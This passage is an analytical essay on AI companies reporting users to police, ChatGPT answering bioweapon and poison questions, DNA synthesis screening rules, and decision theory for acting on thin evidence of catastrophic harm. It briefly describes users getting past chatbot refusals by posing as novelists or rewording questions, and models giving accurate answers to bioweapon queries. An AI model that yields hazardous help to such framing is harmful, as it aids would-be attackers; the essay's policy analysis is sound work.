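OpenAI treats users who may harm themselves differently from those who may harm others. CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* explains that, to protect users' privacy, OpenAI's 2025 policy was not to refer self-harm cases to the police automatically. But some people are a danger to both themselves and others, as Van Rootselaar was, and many more people in distress will say violent things about an ex-husband or a boss without meaning them. The looser OpenAI's criteria are, the more such people it will refer. An armed officer arriving without warning may frighten someone already in crisis, and the visit could even lead to violence.

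Since July 2026, parents whose accounts are linked to a teenager's get an alert if OpenAI deactivates the teenager's account over violence. This is milder than telling the police, and in most families it is probably a better first step. But the parent may be in danger too, as in Van Rootselaar's case, where the first victims were her mother and half-brother.

The Florida woman whom Anthropic reported in September told investigators that she used Claude as a diary. Under the Florida statute, a written threat is a crime if the writer sends it in a way that lets another person view it. The company's staff can read messages typed to the chatbot, and a court may have to decide whether that is enough to meet the test.

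Many users seem not to have known that staff could read their chats. When OpenAI disclosed its police referrals in 2025, Futurism collected angry reactions and noted that Altman had recently called for conversations with ChatGPT to be as private as those with a therapist, lawyer or doctor. A public defender wondered what the practice would mean for lawyers who use AI to sort through evidence. The referrals could also have two effects that nobody has measured. People who fear a police visit may stop confiding in the chatbot, including some it would have talked down or sent to a crisis line. Someone planning an attack can also learn to present the plan as part of a novel.

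### When a company searches for the state

A referral lets police read a private conversation without a warrant, which is usually lawful in the United States because the company read it first. The Supreme Court established the rule in *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921), in which a man's former employer had forced open his safes and passed his papers to the Justice Department. The Court let the government keep the papers because no official had been involved in taking them.

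In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), FedEx employees opened a damaged parcel, found white powder and called federal drug agents. The Supreme Court held that the agents could look again at what the employees had already seen, but that the Fourth Amendment still applied if they went further. Lower courts have applied this rule to computers. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched a user's email attachments to known images of child abuse, but no Google employee had opened them. A police officer opened them without a warrant, and the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that this was an unlawful search.

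Human review at an AI company therefore helps prosecutors as well as innocent users. If a reviewer has read only two days of messages but the company sends police the user's whole history, a defence lawyer can argue that the police needed a warrant to read the rest. That argument depends on chat logs being legally private, and courts have not settled whether they are.

If the company was acting as the government's agent, a court may also exclude what the company's own search found. Courts generally ask whether the government knew about the search and encouraged it, and whether the private party was pursuing its own aims. AI companies have their own aims, such as enforcing their usage rules and avoiding litigation. In *United States v. Richardson* (2010), the Fourth Circuit held that AOL was not a government agent when it scanned customers' emails for child abuse images. Federal law required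 AOL to report any such images it found but not to search for them.

By contrast, the Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to railways' drug tests in *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989). Federal rules required railways to test workers after serious accidents and allowed tests in some other situations. The Court held that the Fourth Amendment covered even the optional tests, because the government had removed the legal obstacles to them, made clear that it wanted them and claimed a right to the results, but it upheld the tests as reasonable. A law requiring AI companies to report the threats they come across would look like *Richardson*, while one requiring them to scan every conversation would be hard to distinguish from the compulsory tests in *Skinner*. Heavy official pressure to scan might be enough to bring the scans under the Fourth Amendment even without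 a law.

So far the best-documented pressure has come from Canada. Geist recounts that Justice Minister Sean Fraser, after meeting OpenAI in February, said the company should make changes or the government would regulate. Pressure from a foreign government does not normally make a company an agent of the American government. Canadian courts would apply Canada's own constitution, which in some respects protects suspects more than the American one does. In *R v Buhay* (2003), private security guards found cannabis in a bus station locker and called the police, who seized it without a warrant. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the guards were not state agents, but that the police still needed a warrant.

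These rules matter little in a real emergency, since American police may search without a warrant to save a life. They matter most for reports about vague or distant threats, and looser criteria are likely to produce more of those reports. A strict legal duty to scan could therefore give the police more cases but make some of them harder to prosecute.

### Tarasoff and the duty to warn

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have worked out that she was Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. Officers questioned him, found him rational and let him go after he promised to keep away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her two months later.

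A lawsuit by Tatiana Tarasoff's parents led the California Supreme Court to create the therapist's duty to protect in 1976. The duty covers threats a therapist recognized and threats he should have recognized by professional standards. The court acknowledged that confidentiality matters in therapy but wrote that the privilege "ends where the public peril begins". Justice William Clark, dissenting, predicted that patients would stop talking openly and that therapists would have too many people committed.

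The argument applies fairly naturally to AI companies. OpenAI knew something about Van Rootselaar that nobody else did, and a phone call would have taken almost no effort. Its privacy policy allowed it to share data to protect the public. If ChatGPT coached her, the company also contributed to the danger, unlike the Berkeley psychologist.

But *Tarasoff* is weaker support for British Columbia's lawsuit than it first appears. The psychologist in that case did call the police, but the victim was still killed, and the court objected that nobody had warned her. Four years later, the same court decided *Thompson v. County of Alameda*, in which a county had released a young offender who had said he would kill a child in the neighbourhood, and within a day he did. The court held that officials had no duty to warn the neighbourhood because he had not named a victim. California's legislature later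 limited therapists' liability to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim. Unless Van Rootselaar's chats pointed to her family or her school, OpenAI can argue that even a therapist would have had no duty to warn.

A therapist has also met the patient and trained for years to assess him, while OpenAI's reviewers have only a transcript from one of hundreds of millions of users. A court could still hold the company to a lesser duty than a therapist's, such as referring a case when its own reviewers find the risk credible. That might lead companies to avoid recording such findings, and it would give them the same incentive to over-report that banks have. Tom's Hardware counted 37 other US lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge when British Columbia filed its claim in September 2026, so OpenAI already has good reason to refer more people, whatever the courts decide.

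### Canada's response

In April 2026 Canada had no law requiring AI companies to report threats. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, had asked for one in February. He told paNOW that a clear threshold for reporting would protect the companies as well as the public, because the companies would be following the law when they disclosed a user's data. The law professor Emily Laidlaw warned in The Logic that the government would have to define any threshold very narrowly.

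The federal government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, in June. It would create a Digital Safety Commission and make chatbot companies reduce the risk of harmful content, including encouragement of violence. According to Bruno (2026), in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*, chatbots would have to interrupt certain crisis conversations and direct the user to human help. This rule would not require companies to report the user, so it would not settle the question Eby raised. Officials expected the bill to take about a year to pass and the regulator another 18 months to set up.

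The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, also wants changes to the Criminal Code so that prosecutors can hold AI companies accountable. Diab told CityNews that the existing offences and the bill would be enough. The bill was still before Parliament at the end of September, when Prime Minister Mark Carney promised that Parliament would address AI safety during the session.

Civil-liberties groups worry more about the government's reaction than about OpenAI's threshold. In *The danger of government-controlled Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms complains that public debate moved quickly from gun control to the supposed failures of AI companies. On a separate matter, *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada* reported that OpenAI had broken privacy law by collecting too much personal information to train ChatGPT. A duty to monitor conversations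 for threats would give OpenAI a reason to examine still more personal information.

Geist (2026) wants companies to first publish the standards they use for referrals and, once a year, the number of users they report. He would have the government write common standards only if the companies' own look too strict. OpenAI has since done part of this by describing its process and releasing one quarterly total. Neither disclosure would let an outsider work out how many of the 200 referrals involved dangerous people.

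## Requests for help with biological weapons

OpenAI's criteria for referring users to the police concern violence that may be imminent. Someone who asks a chatbot about making a pathogen usually names no victim or date, and most people who ask will never hurt anyone. A single message of this kind is therefore weaker evidence of a planned attack than a threat to shoot someone, but a biological attack could kill far more people than a shooting.

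### The July 2026 report

In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT about making biological weapons or poisons. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) describes the Journal's sources as current and former employees of big AI companies, policy advisers, and researchers who study biological weapons. Experts who later reviewed the conversations judged some of ChatGPT's answers accurate. OpenAI banned the users but did not tell the authorities.

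OpenAI told the Journal that most of the questions were about poisons. That makes "hundreds" somewhat less alarming, because a poisoner can usually harm only a few people, while an infectious disease can spread. *ChatGPT, în centrul unui scandal uriaș*, an article on the Romanian site Realitatea.net, reports that the Journal could not tell whether the users wanted a weapon or were testing the chatbot's limits. In one case in the article, a user asked how to make a poison, got an answer, and then reportedly spoke of killing his parents. Seeking a poison and naming victims is much stronger evidence of intent than asking about a toxin alone. If he seemed at all serious, OpenAI's silence is hard to defend.

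The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that in the summer of 2025 OpenAI internally flagged its GPT-5 model as high-risk because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards. Employees kept finding worrying answers after the release, yet OpenAI lowered the rating that autumn. Executives reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers. That concern is reasonable, since a refusal can delay someone working on a vaccine, but with fewer refusals OpenAI has to rely more on what it does after a worrying conversation.

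OpenAI replied that it trains its models to refuse harmful requests and reports users when it sees an imminent and credible risk. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries* notes that US law does not generally require such reports, and that people had sent similar requests to Claude, Gemini and Grok. DonanımHaber, a Turkish technology site, reports in an article titled *Wall Street Journal* that a House bill introduced in June would give developers of advanced models seven days to tell the Commerce Department about safety incidents involving biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear threats. A question the model refused might not count as an incident.

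It is unclear whether OpenAI would report the same users today. Pearl dates the requests to the summer of 2025, but the Romanian article dates the conversations to early 2026, around the time OpenAI loosened its criteria for reporting violence. The man who mentioned his parents would probably meet the looser criteria, but someone who only asked about a pathogen probably would not. In its reply, as reported, OpenAI did not mention a separate standard for biological weapons.

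### Who asks, and what would tell them apart

Many kinds of people could send nearly the same question. The facts that would distinguish them are mostly outside the conversation, and often someone other than the AI company knows them.

| Who might ask | What would help to identify them | Who could know it |
|---|---|---|
| Student | The question fits a course | The school |
| Novelist | More interest in the plot than in a method that works | The AI company, from the rest of the chat |
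| Biologist | A laboratory approved for such work | The employer |
| Safety tester | An agreement to test the model | The AI company |
| Curious person | One question after a news story, then nothing | The AI company |
| Would-be poisoner | A grudge against a particular person | Family, police, sometimes the AI company |
| Would-be mass attacker | Attempts to get materials or laboratory space | Sellers and landlords |

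A user's stated purpose proves little because an attacker can pose as a crime writer. The MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt sometimes does this when he tests chatbots, according to MIT Media Lab's *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*.

Some of these facts are worth far more than others. Imagine that 500 users ask about a pathogen and one of them is planning an attack, so the odds that any given user is the attacker are 1 to 499. (All the numbers here are invented.) The company notices that a user keeps rewording the question after refusals. If 80 percent of attackers do this and 20 percent of everyone else, the odds rise fourfold, to a probability of about 0.8 percent. Now suppose a seller notices the same user trying to buy dangerous biological material without a good reason. If half of attackers do that and only one in 1,000 of the others, the odds rise 500-fold:

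$$\frac{1}{499} \times \frac{0.5}{0.001} \approx 1 \text{ (odds)}, \quad \text{a probability of about 50 percent}$$

The attempted purchase is much better evidence than anything in the chat, but the AI company never sees it.

### What happened when novices tried

Most people who ask could not make a weapon even if they wanted to. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much AI changes that in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston with almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how, and trained them only in safety and in using AI.

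Seventy-seven randomly chosen participants could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the AI users did (5.2 percent), and so did five of the others (6.6 percent).

The trial had only nine successes in total, so it cannot rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. The 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate with AI runs from 0.24 to 2.62 times the rate without it. If the true rate without AI is 6.6 percent, AI might have cut it to 1.6 percent or raised it to 17 percent. The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

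Other results suggest that AI helped a little. AI users got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In the task of keeping cells alive, 68.8 percent of AI users succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, and the AI users finished about six days sooner. After the trial, the researchers added a statistical model that pooled all the tasks. They used it to estimate that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

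Bad advice seems to have been part of the problem. The models often gave wrong answers when participants had to work with genetic sequences, and beginners could not easily spot the mistakes. According to Homeland Security News Wire, a later analysis of the transcripts by the research groups SecureBio and RAND also found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because laboratory skills are easier to copy from a video.

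The trial was easier than real life in some ways and harder in others. Participants did not have to find a laboratory or buy materials, and the models had their safety classifiers switched off. But participants could not study at home or ask another person for help, and they had to stop after eight weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

OpenAI flagged GPT-5 as high-risk in the summer of 2025, before these results came out in February 2026. By that summer, models already beat experts on some written biology tests, which had led researchers and policy experts to worry about how much they might help beginners. Participants got GPT-5 only about two weeks before the trial ended, so the result is little evidence about that model. Hong and colleagues also point to newer specialized systems that make fewer mistakes with sequences. If a developer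 waited for this kind of evidence before adding safeguards, the model would always be old by the time it was protected.

A trained biologist can recognize a wrong answer and knows what to ask next, so a model may help her more than it helps a beginner. This makes it harder to screen users, because skill and laboratory access make a malicious person more dangerous but also make that person's questions look legitimate.

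### How sellers screen orders for synthetic DNA

Companies that make DNA to order see a later and more revealing step than chatbot providers do. A customer sends a genetic sequence, and the company makes the DNA and ships it. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* calls these companies one of the few chokepoints between digital knowledge and a real biological capability. They can check an order whether the customer designed it with ChatGPT, with an open-weight model or without any AI. These checks don't catch most poisons, because making those doesn't involve ordering DNA.

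HHS (2023), the US health department, recommended roughly these steps:

1. Software compares the order with sequences of concern, which are stretches of genetic code linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins.
2. The seller verifies the customer's identity.
3. If the software finds a match, staff ask what the customer needs the material for and check the answer.
4. The seller ships the order, delays it or refuses it, and the customer's institution keeps a record of any sequence of concern.

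The third step depends on legitimate need, meaning a good reason for having the material that someone else can confirm. Federal Register's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023) recommends that sellers keep risky genetic material from people with no "legitimate, bona fide, and peaceful purpose". The customer has to show a reason for having the DNA, unlike in policing, where an officer needs a reason to suspect someone. If a vaccine researcher orders part of a dangerous virus, for example, the software correctly flags the order. She then names her laboratory, describes the project, and puts the seller in touch with the biosafety officer, who confirms both, so nobody has to decide whether she seems like a terrorist.

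HHS guidance tells sellers to follow up on any "red flags" that come up while they verify a customer. It also asks customers who pass the material on, for example to a colleague, to make sure the recipient has a legitimate use too.

Sellers do not seem to publish regularly how many of their flags are false alarms, so there is no good rate to compare with those of banks or OpenAI. Nearly all flagged customers are probably legitimate, because the people who study dangerous pathogens are the ones who most often need their sequences. Some flags are also biologically meaningless, since harmless organisms share stretches of DNA with dangerous ones. The 2024 US rules let sellers exempt matches with no known risk without checking the customer's legitimacy (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2025). Those rules had sellers screen stretches of 200 nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code).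 The November 2026 rules cover orders as short as 50 nucleotides, which will probably produce more false alarms.

Each false alarm costs money. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins, told the Missouri public radio station KBIA that a near match takes up the time of a "highly-paid employee", while the price of making genes keeps falling. If one order in 50 needs $200 of staff time (invented figures), screening adds an average of $4 per order. That is 0.4 percent of a $1,000 order but 8 percent of a $50 one. A competitor who skips the check can charge less.

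### The US rules in late 2026

The US government first published guidance on nucleic acid synthesis screening in 2010, as voluntary good practice. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) describes how the Biden administration later made screening a condition of research funding, under the same executive order that covered large AI training runs. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* notes that President Trump ordered agencies in May 2025 to revise or replace that framework.

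The replacement policy came out on November 5, 2026, 15 months late. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the main terms. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with software tested by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop synthesizers, which print DNA inside a laboratory, must block any job that a verified screener has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

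A doubtful order can now reach the FBI in two ways. Suppliers report concerns they cannot resolve, which gives the customer a chance to explain first. But the verified screeners will also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities. If that includes every match, the government will receive the vaccine researcher's name even though she had a good explanation, much as a bank reports every large cash deposit. NIST still has to standardize the procedures, and its definition of a flagged order will strongly affect how many legitimate customers are reported.

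Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole institution. This gives universities a strong reason to supervise their staff, though it may also make them wary of risky but useful projects.

The new US policy on synthetic DNA does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, 王 (2026) relays three experts' comments to Science magazine. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubted that NIST would have the money for the work. Esvelt hoped that suppliers would start screening all their customers, but worried that someone could still split an order among several suppliers. Gronvall pointed out that the policy leaves out benchtop machines already in use, and that there are other ways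 of altering DNA.

Two bipartisan bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could close some of these gaps, and NTI wants Congress to merge them into one that covers every supplier. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in June calling for mandatory screening, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) by FAI, a think tank that helped organize the letter. The AI companies have an interest in this because DNA companies would pay for the screening. But leaders of American DNA companies signed too, and a rule covering every supplier would stop less careful competitors from undercutting them.

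No American law can cover every seller. About 34 percent of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China, according to ChinaTalk, and a customer whom an American company refuses could try one of those. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign companies may nonetheless adopt American screening requirements to sell to American customers. That could work for large exporters, but a small supplier with no American customers has no such incentive.

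### Verified access to biology models

OpenAI applies a version of the legitimate-need test for its own models. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* invites organisations to describe themselves and what they want to do. Approved organisations can use the company's main models for legitimate biological work with fewer automatic restrictions.

A second scheme covers GPT-Rosalind, a specialist model for biology and drug discovery. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced the model in April as a preview. Eligible organisations worldwide have been able to apply since September 11. OpenAI's *Request access*, the application page for the preview, listed principles for judging applicants, the first being whether the organisation was "engaged in legitimate scientific research".

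A DNA seller can check each risky order against the customer's explanation, but an approved organisation can ask the model thousands of questions that nobody foresaw when it applied. Approval is therefore weaker evidence of how the model will be used in any particular case. A company might join to develop a cancer drug, and one employee might then ask about something different. OpenAI still has to monitor what people do after it approves their organisation, and it relies on the organisation to know its own staff.

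### Institution and purpose instead of intent

Checking an applicant's institution and purpose is more accurate than guessing at intent, but only because they are easier to verify. OpenAI can confirm that a laboratory exists and that its director knows about a project, but it cannot rule out that someone there will misuse the model. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001 came from a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, who would have passed almost any check of this kind.

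The check is also fairer in some respects. Everyone who wants the capability must meet the same requirements, and applicants can find out in advance what they need to provide. A refusal means that the applicant has not shown a need, which is much milder than a finding that they seem dangerous. People who write about violence for a living, or who phrase things oddly, have less to fear from this check than from software that screens their conversations.

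A rule that admits only people at recognized institutions refuses the same honest people every time they apply. In an invented example, 1,000 honest people want a biology model, of whom 900 work at recognized institutions and 100 work alone. Another ten people would misuse it, and three of them have institutional jobs. The rule keeps out seven of the ten, but it also turns away all 100 honest people who work alone. A classifier of intent might have the same totals, but it would spread its 100 mistaken refusals over all 1,000 honest people.

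This is close to how access to GPT-Rosalind works. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* directs applicants to a route for their organisation or laboratory, and warns that a subscription alone does not provide access. OpenAI's cyber scheme, by contrast, has a tier for individuals. There is some reason for the difference, because a security researcher can do serious work alone with a laptop, while most serious biology needs a laboratory, which usually has someone in charge who can answer questions. But a retired virologist analysing published data or a journalist checking a company's safety claims needs no laboratory, and a scientist at a small institute in a poor country may have one that OpenAI has never heard of.

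The November DNA policy treats independent researchers in almost the opposite way, because it does not apply to them unless they take federal money. They can buy from any supplier willing to sell, while a university professor with a federal grant must use a certified one. If the people with the least supervision are the greater worry, the policy puts the stricter rule on the wrong group. A law covering every order would fix that, but independent researchers would then have to prove a legitimate need without an employer to confirm it. A community laboratory's biosafety officer who knows their work could, for example, confirm it instead, or a university could sponsor a single project.

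## Whether severe harm justifies acting on thin evidence

The November 2026 DNA policy makes certified suppliers screen every order, although hardly any of their customers mean harm, because one misused order could start an epidemic. People often apply similar reasoning to individuals, arguing that if the possible harm is severe enough, a company or government should act against someone even on very weak evidence. The argument is sound up to a point, and writing it as a formula helps find that point.

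### A threshold that falls as the harm grows

Let *p* be the probability that a particular person will cause a harm, *H* the size of the harm in dollars, *e* the share of it that acting would avert, and *C* the cost of acting, including the cost to the person if they are innocent. The argument is that a company should act whenever the harm it averts on average is worth more than the cost:

$$p \times e \times H > C, \quad \text{that is, whenever} \quad p > \frac{C}{e \times H}$$

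A bank makes a similar calculation when it decides whether to file a suspicious-activity report, but it counts only its own costs.

A background check might cost $1,000 in staff time and inconvenience and avert 1 percent of the harm, because most attackers would pass it or find another way. (Both numbers are invented.) If the potential harm is $10 billion, the check averts $100 million of it, so it is worth doing when the chance that the person would cause the harm is above 1 in 100,000. For a harm of $1 trillion, the threshold is 1 in 10 million.

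If one user in a million is dangerous, the formula justifies checking a user for the $10 billion harm only when a signal raises that probability at least tenfold. For the $1 trillion harm, the probability is already ten times the threshold without any signal, so the formula justifies checking every user, even a pensioner who only asks for recipes.

A severe enough harm can justify a light check on everybody, but its severity alone is no reason to single anyone out. Suppose a company says it must investigate a user over one odd question because a pandemic would be so terrible. If that danger would justify the check even without the question, the company should check everyone else too. To treat her differently, it has to show how much the question raises the probability that she is dangerous.

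### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that every dangerous user will cause the harm. If one in a million of 100 million users did $1 trillion of damage, the total would be $100 trillion, close to the world's annual economic output. Nothing on that scale has happened. Most people who want to commit a mass attack give up, fail or get caught, and few of the novices in the Boston laboratory trial completed even its central tasks. If one in 10,000 would-be attackers succeeded, *p* for a random user would be 1 in 10 billion, and the check would be worth at most $1 per person. Even for a user flagged by the classifier in the first section's example, the check would be worth only $900, slightly less than it costs.

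Attackers can also go elsewhere. Suppose 19 out of 20 attackers the check would have stopped switch to an open-weight model and carry on. Then *e* falls from 1 percent to 0.05 percent, and the threshold for the $1 trillion harm rises from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 500,000. A random user, at one in a million, no longer meets it, so the case for checking everybody fails even though the harm is as large as before.

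The formula already weighs the cost of checking each person against the chance that the person is dangerous, so a large total cost from false positives is not in itself an objection. But some costs arise only when a company checks many people, and the company will miss them if it considers each case separately. If it checks 100,000 innocent users, biologists may hear about it and stop using the model for legitimate work. If the lost research is worth $500 million, that adds $5,000 to the cost of each check and makes the threshold six times as high.

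The most serious problem is that *p* is usually a guess. Imagine an analyst who is 90 percent sure that a user's chance of causing the $1 trillion harm is 1 in 10 billion, but allows a 10 percent chance that it is 1 in 1 million. The average is about 1 in 10 million, which just meets the original threshold. Nearly all of that average comes from the 10 percent, a figure the analyst may have little basis for choosing. With ordinary crimes, analysts can eventually use experience to correct bad estimates, but nobody has a record of trillion-dollar attacks by chatbot users to check against. An official who wants to act can also justify doing so by assuming a larger *H*.

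### The one percent doctrine

In November 2001, US intelligence officers briefed Vice-President Dick Cheney about Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, a former senior figure in Pakistan's nuclear programme who had met Osama bin Laden in Kandahar shortly before the September 11 attacks. The officers did not know whether Mahmood had offered to help al-Qaida build a bomb. According to a 2006 book by the journalist Ron Suskind, Cheney said that if there was even a 1 percent chance of Pakistani scientists helping al-Qaida to get the bomb, the government had to treat it "as a certainty, in terms of our response". Suskind read the passage aloud in PBS's *The One Percent Doctrine*.

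The American Prospect's *Doctrinal Errors* objects that Cheney's one percent doctrine separates analysis from action and makes suspicion alone enough to act on. Paulos (2006), in *Cheney's One Percent Doctrine*, quotes Suskind's view that the bar for evidence was so low that the word "evidence" almost didn't apply.

In the formula, the doctrine replaces *p* with 1 as soon as *p* reaches 1 percent. Suppose the harm is $10 billion and acting on a real lead averts 1 percent of it. A lead with a 1 percent chance of being real then justifies spending up to $1 million, but treating it as certain would justify $100 million. An agency that treated 100 such leads as certain could spend $10 billion to avert, on average, $100 million of harm.

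In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, in the London Review of Books, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron describes the harms of Cheney's doctrine, which treats a 1 percent chance of a threat as a certainty. Many people would permit torture if they knew that a prisoner had hidden a nuclear bomb in a city. The doctrine permits it even when there is only a small chance that the bomb exists and the prisoner knows where it is, which is nothing like the case those people imagined. The doctrine also made the evidence about Iraq's weapons nearly irrelevant, because even a one-in-five chance that Saddam Hussein had them was far above the threshold. The war killed tens or hundreds of thousands of Iraqis.

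The doctrine can be read more reasonably as a call for urgent investigation. Cheney was speaking about a nuclear weapon two months after the attacks, and a 1 percent chance of that deserves one. Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) points out that the Bush administration obviously did not treat every 1 percent threat as a certainty. But officials don't need the doctrine to investigate urgently, because the ordinary formula already justifies a large effort at 1 percent, so the doctrine makes a difference only when it permits something that a 1 percent chance would not justify.

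### Posner and Sunstein on catastrophic risk

Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, wanted governments to take unlikely catastrophes more seriously while still weighing costs against benefits. For cases where nobody knows the probability of a catastrophe, his 2004 book *Catastrophe* suggested dividing what a government spends on preventing it by what it would cost. The result is the probability that the spending implies. For example, a company that pays $1,000 to check a user is behaving as if that user had at least a 1 in 10 million chance of causing a $10 billion harm. The company's staff can then ask themselves whether they believe that. The method exposes careless assumptions, but it can't supply the right probability, and a frightened official may just accept the implied one.

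In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2006) gives better reasons than Cheney's for taking special precautions against the worst case. People sometimes underestimate how much an unlikely catastrophe matters. Politicians put off precautions because the costs come at once and the benefits may come long after they have left office. And sometimes nobody can put a probability on the outcome. All three reasons apply to AI screening. A false alarm immediately loses a company customers and draws angry posts, whereas nobody sees the attacks that its screening prevents.

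Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) borrows the idea of an option from finance. It argues that when regulators don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is, they should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. A DNA seller keeps such an option when it delays a doubtful order for a week. The delay inconveniences the customer, but the seller can still ship the order if the customer has a good explanation, and it can't get the DNA back once it has shipped.

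Sunstein also made one of the best-known objections to precaution. His *Paralyzing Principle*, published by the Cato Institute, argues that a strict precautionary principle "forbids all courses of action, including inaction". If an AI company answers a question about a virus, the user might be planning an attack. If it refuses, it might delay a vaccine by a month during an epidemic. Both choices have a terrible worst case, so a rule against risking such outcomes gives the company no way to choose between them.

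The same difficulty affects maximin, the rule of choosing, under uncertainty, the option whose worst outcome is least bad. *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, which mentions artificial intelligence as a possible application, warns that maximin, though tempting, has serious problems when eliminating the worst case would impose high costs, create uncertain risks of its own, or rule out large benefits or "miracles". For example, someone who expects AI to cure cancers has to count the cures that heavy screening would delay.

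Waldron criticizes Sunstein for saying too little about who bears the losses. The formula gives the same answer whether 1,000 people each lose $10 or one emigrant loses $10,000, but few people would call those outcomes equally fair. Economists also often measure a loss by what the person would pay to avoid it. A refugee without an accepted passport might pay $20 to keep her chatbot account and a consultant $2,000, mostly because the consultant has more money. Excluding the refugee would then count as the smaller loss, so a company minimizing *C* would aim its checks at the poor.

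### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white (useful) and some are grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that destroys the civilization that invents it unless that civilization changes drastically. His main example is "easy nukes", a hypothetical world in which anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Banning the materials or research into the physics would have failed, and a few people would have used the bomb whatever the penalty.

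Bostrom calls such people the "apocalyptic residual" and thinks it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. If each of them could destroy a city, ordinary policing could not stop them all. States would need what he calls preventive policing, the ability to stop anyone who begins preparing a mass attack. His example is a necklace with cameras and microphones that everyone has to wear. Software scans the recordings, and officers review anything suspicious. The system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of the world's output.

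In this case, every person meets the threshold without any signal, and Bostrom argues that surviving it might require the state to watch everyone. He leaves open whether that would be worth the dangers. Without such a system, he says, states might preemptively lock people up if "unreliable indicators" suggested a more than 1 percent chance that they would attempt to destroy a city. He thinks that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

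The formula would justify much more than that. Suppose a year's detention costs $1 million per person, including the value of a year's freedom, and detaining an attacker averts 90 percent of a $1 trillion harm. The threshold is then about 1 in 900,000, so the government could jail roughly 900,000 innocent people for each attacker. Even people in Bostrom's frightened society would apparently want far better evidence than the formula requires before detaining anyone.

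Critics sometimes read Nick Bostrom as recommending these measures, but he told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". It describes what a world with a black ball in it would need. The paper calls its case *pro tanto*, meaning that it gives a reason in favour that other reasons may outweigh. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues against Bostrom, and its author admitted in a discussion of the essay to having blurred this distinction.

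*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* argues that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. This is less reassuring than it seems, because in the easy-nukes case even one person in 100 million would be too many. A stronger reply is that no known technology makes mass destruction that easy. Bostrom regards the existence of a black ball as an open question, and a model that gives a novice slightly better laboratory advice provides far less destructive power than a bomb made of glass and a battery.

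A stronger reply is that the surveillance system could itself cause a catastrophe, because a government that can stop any plot can also stop any opposition. Bostrom concedes that a system built for emergencies and left switched off would be "turnkey totalitarianism", which a later government could turn on. Technical safeguards might help, such as requiring several independent bodies to approve each use. His best answer is that a dangerous discovery might leave only days to respond, and nobody can build a reliable surveillance system that quickly. He adds that a system built carefully in a calm period might prevent a worse one from being built in a panic.

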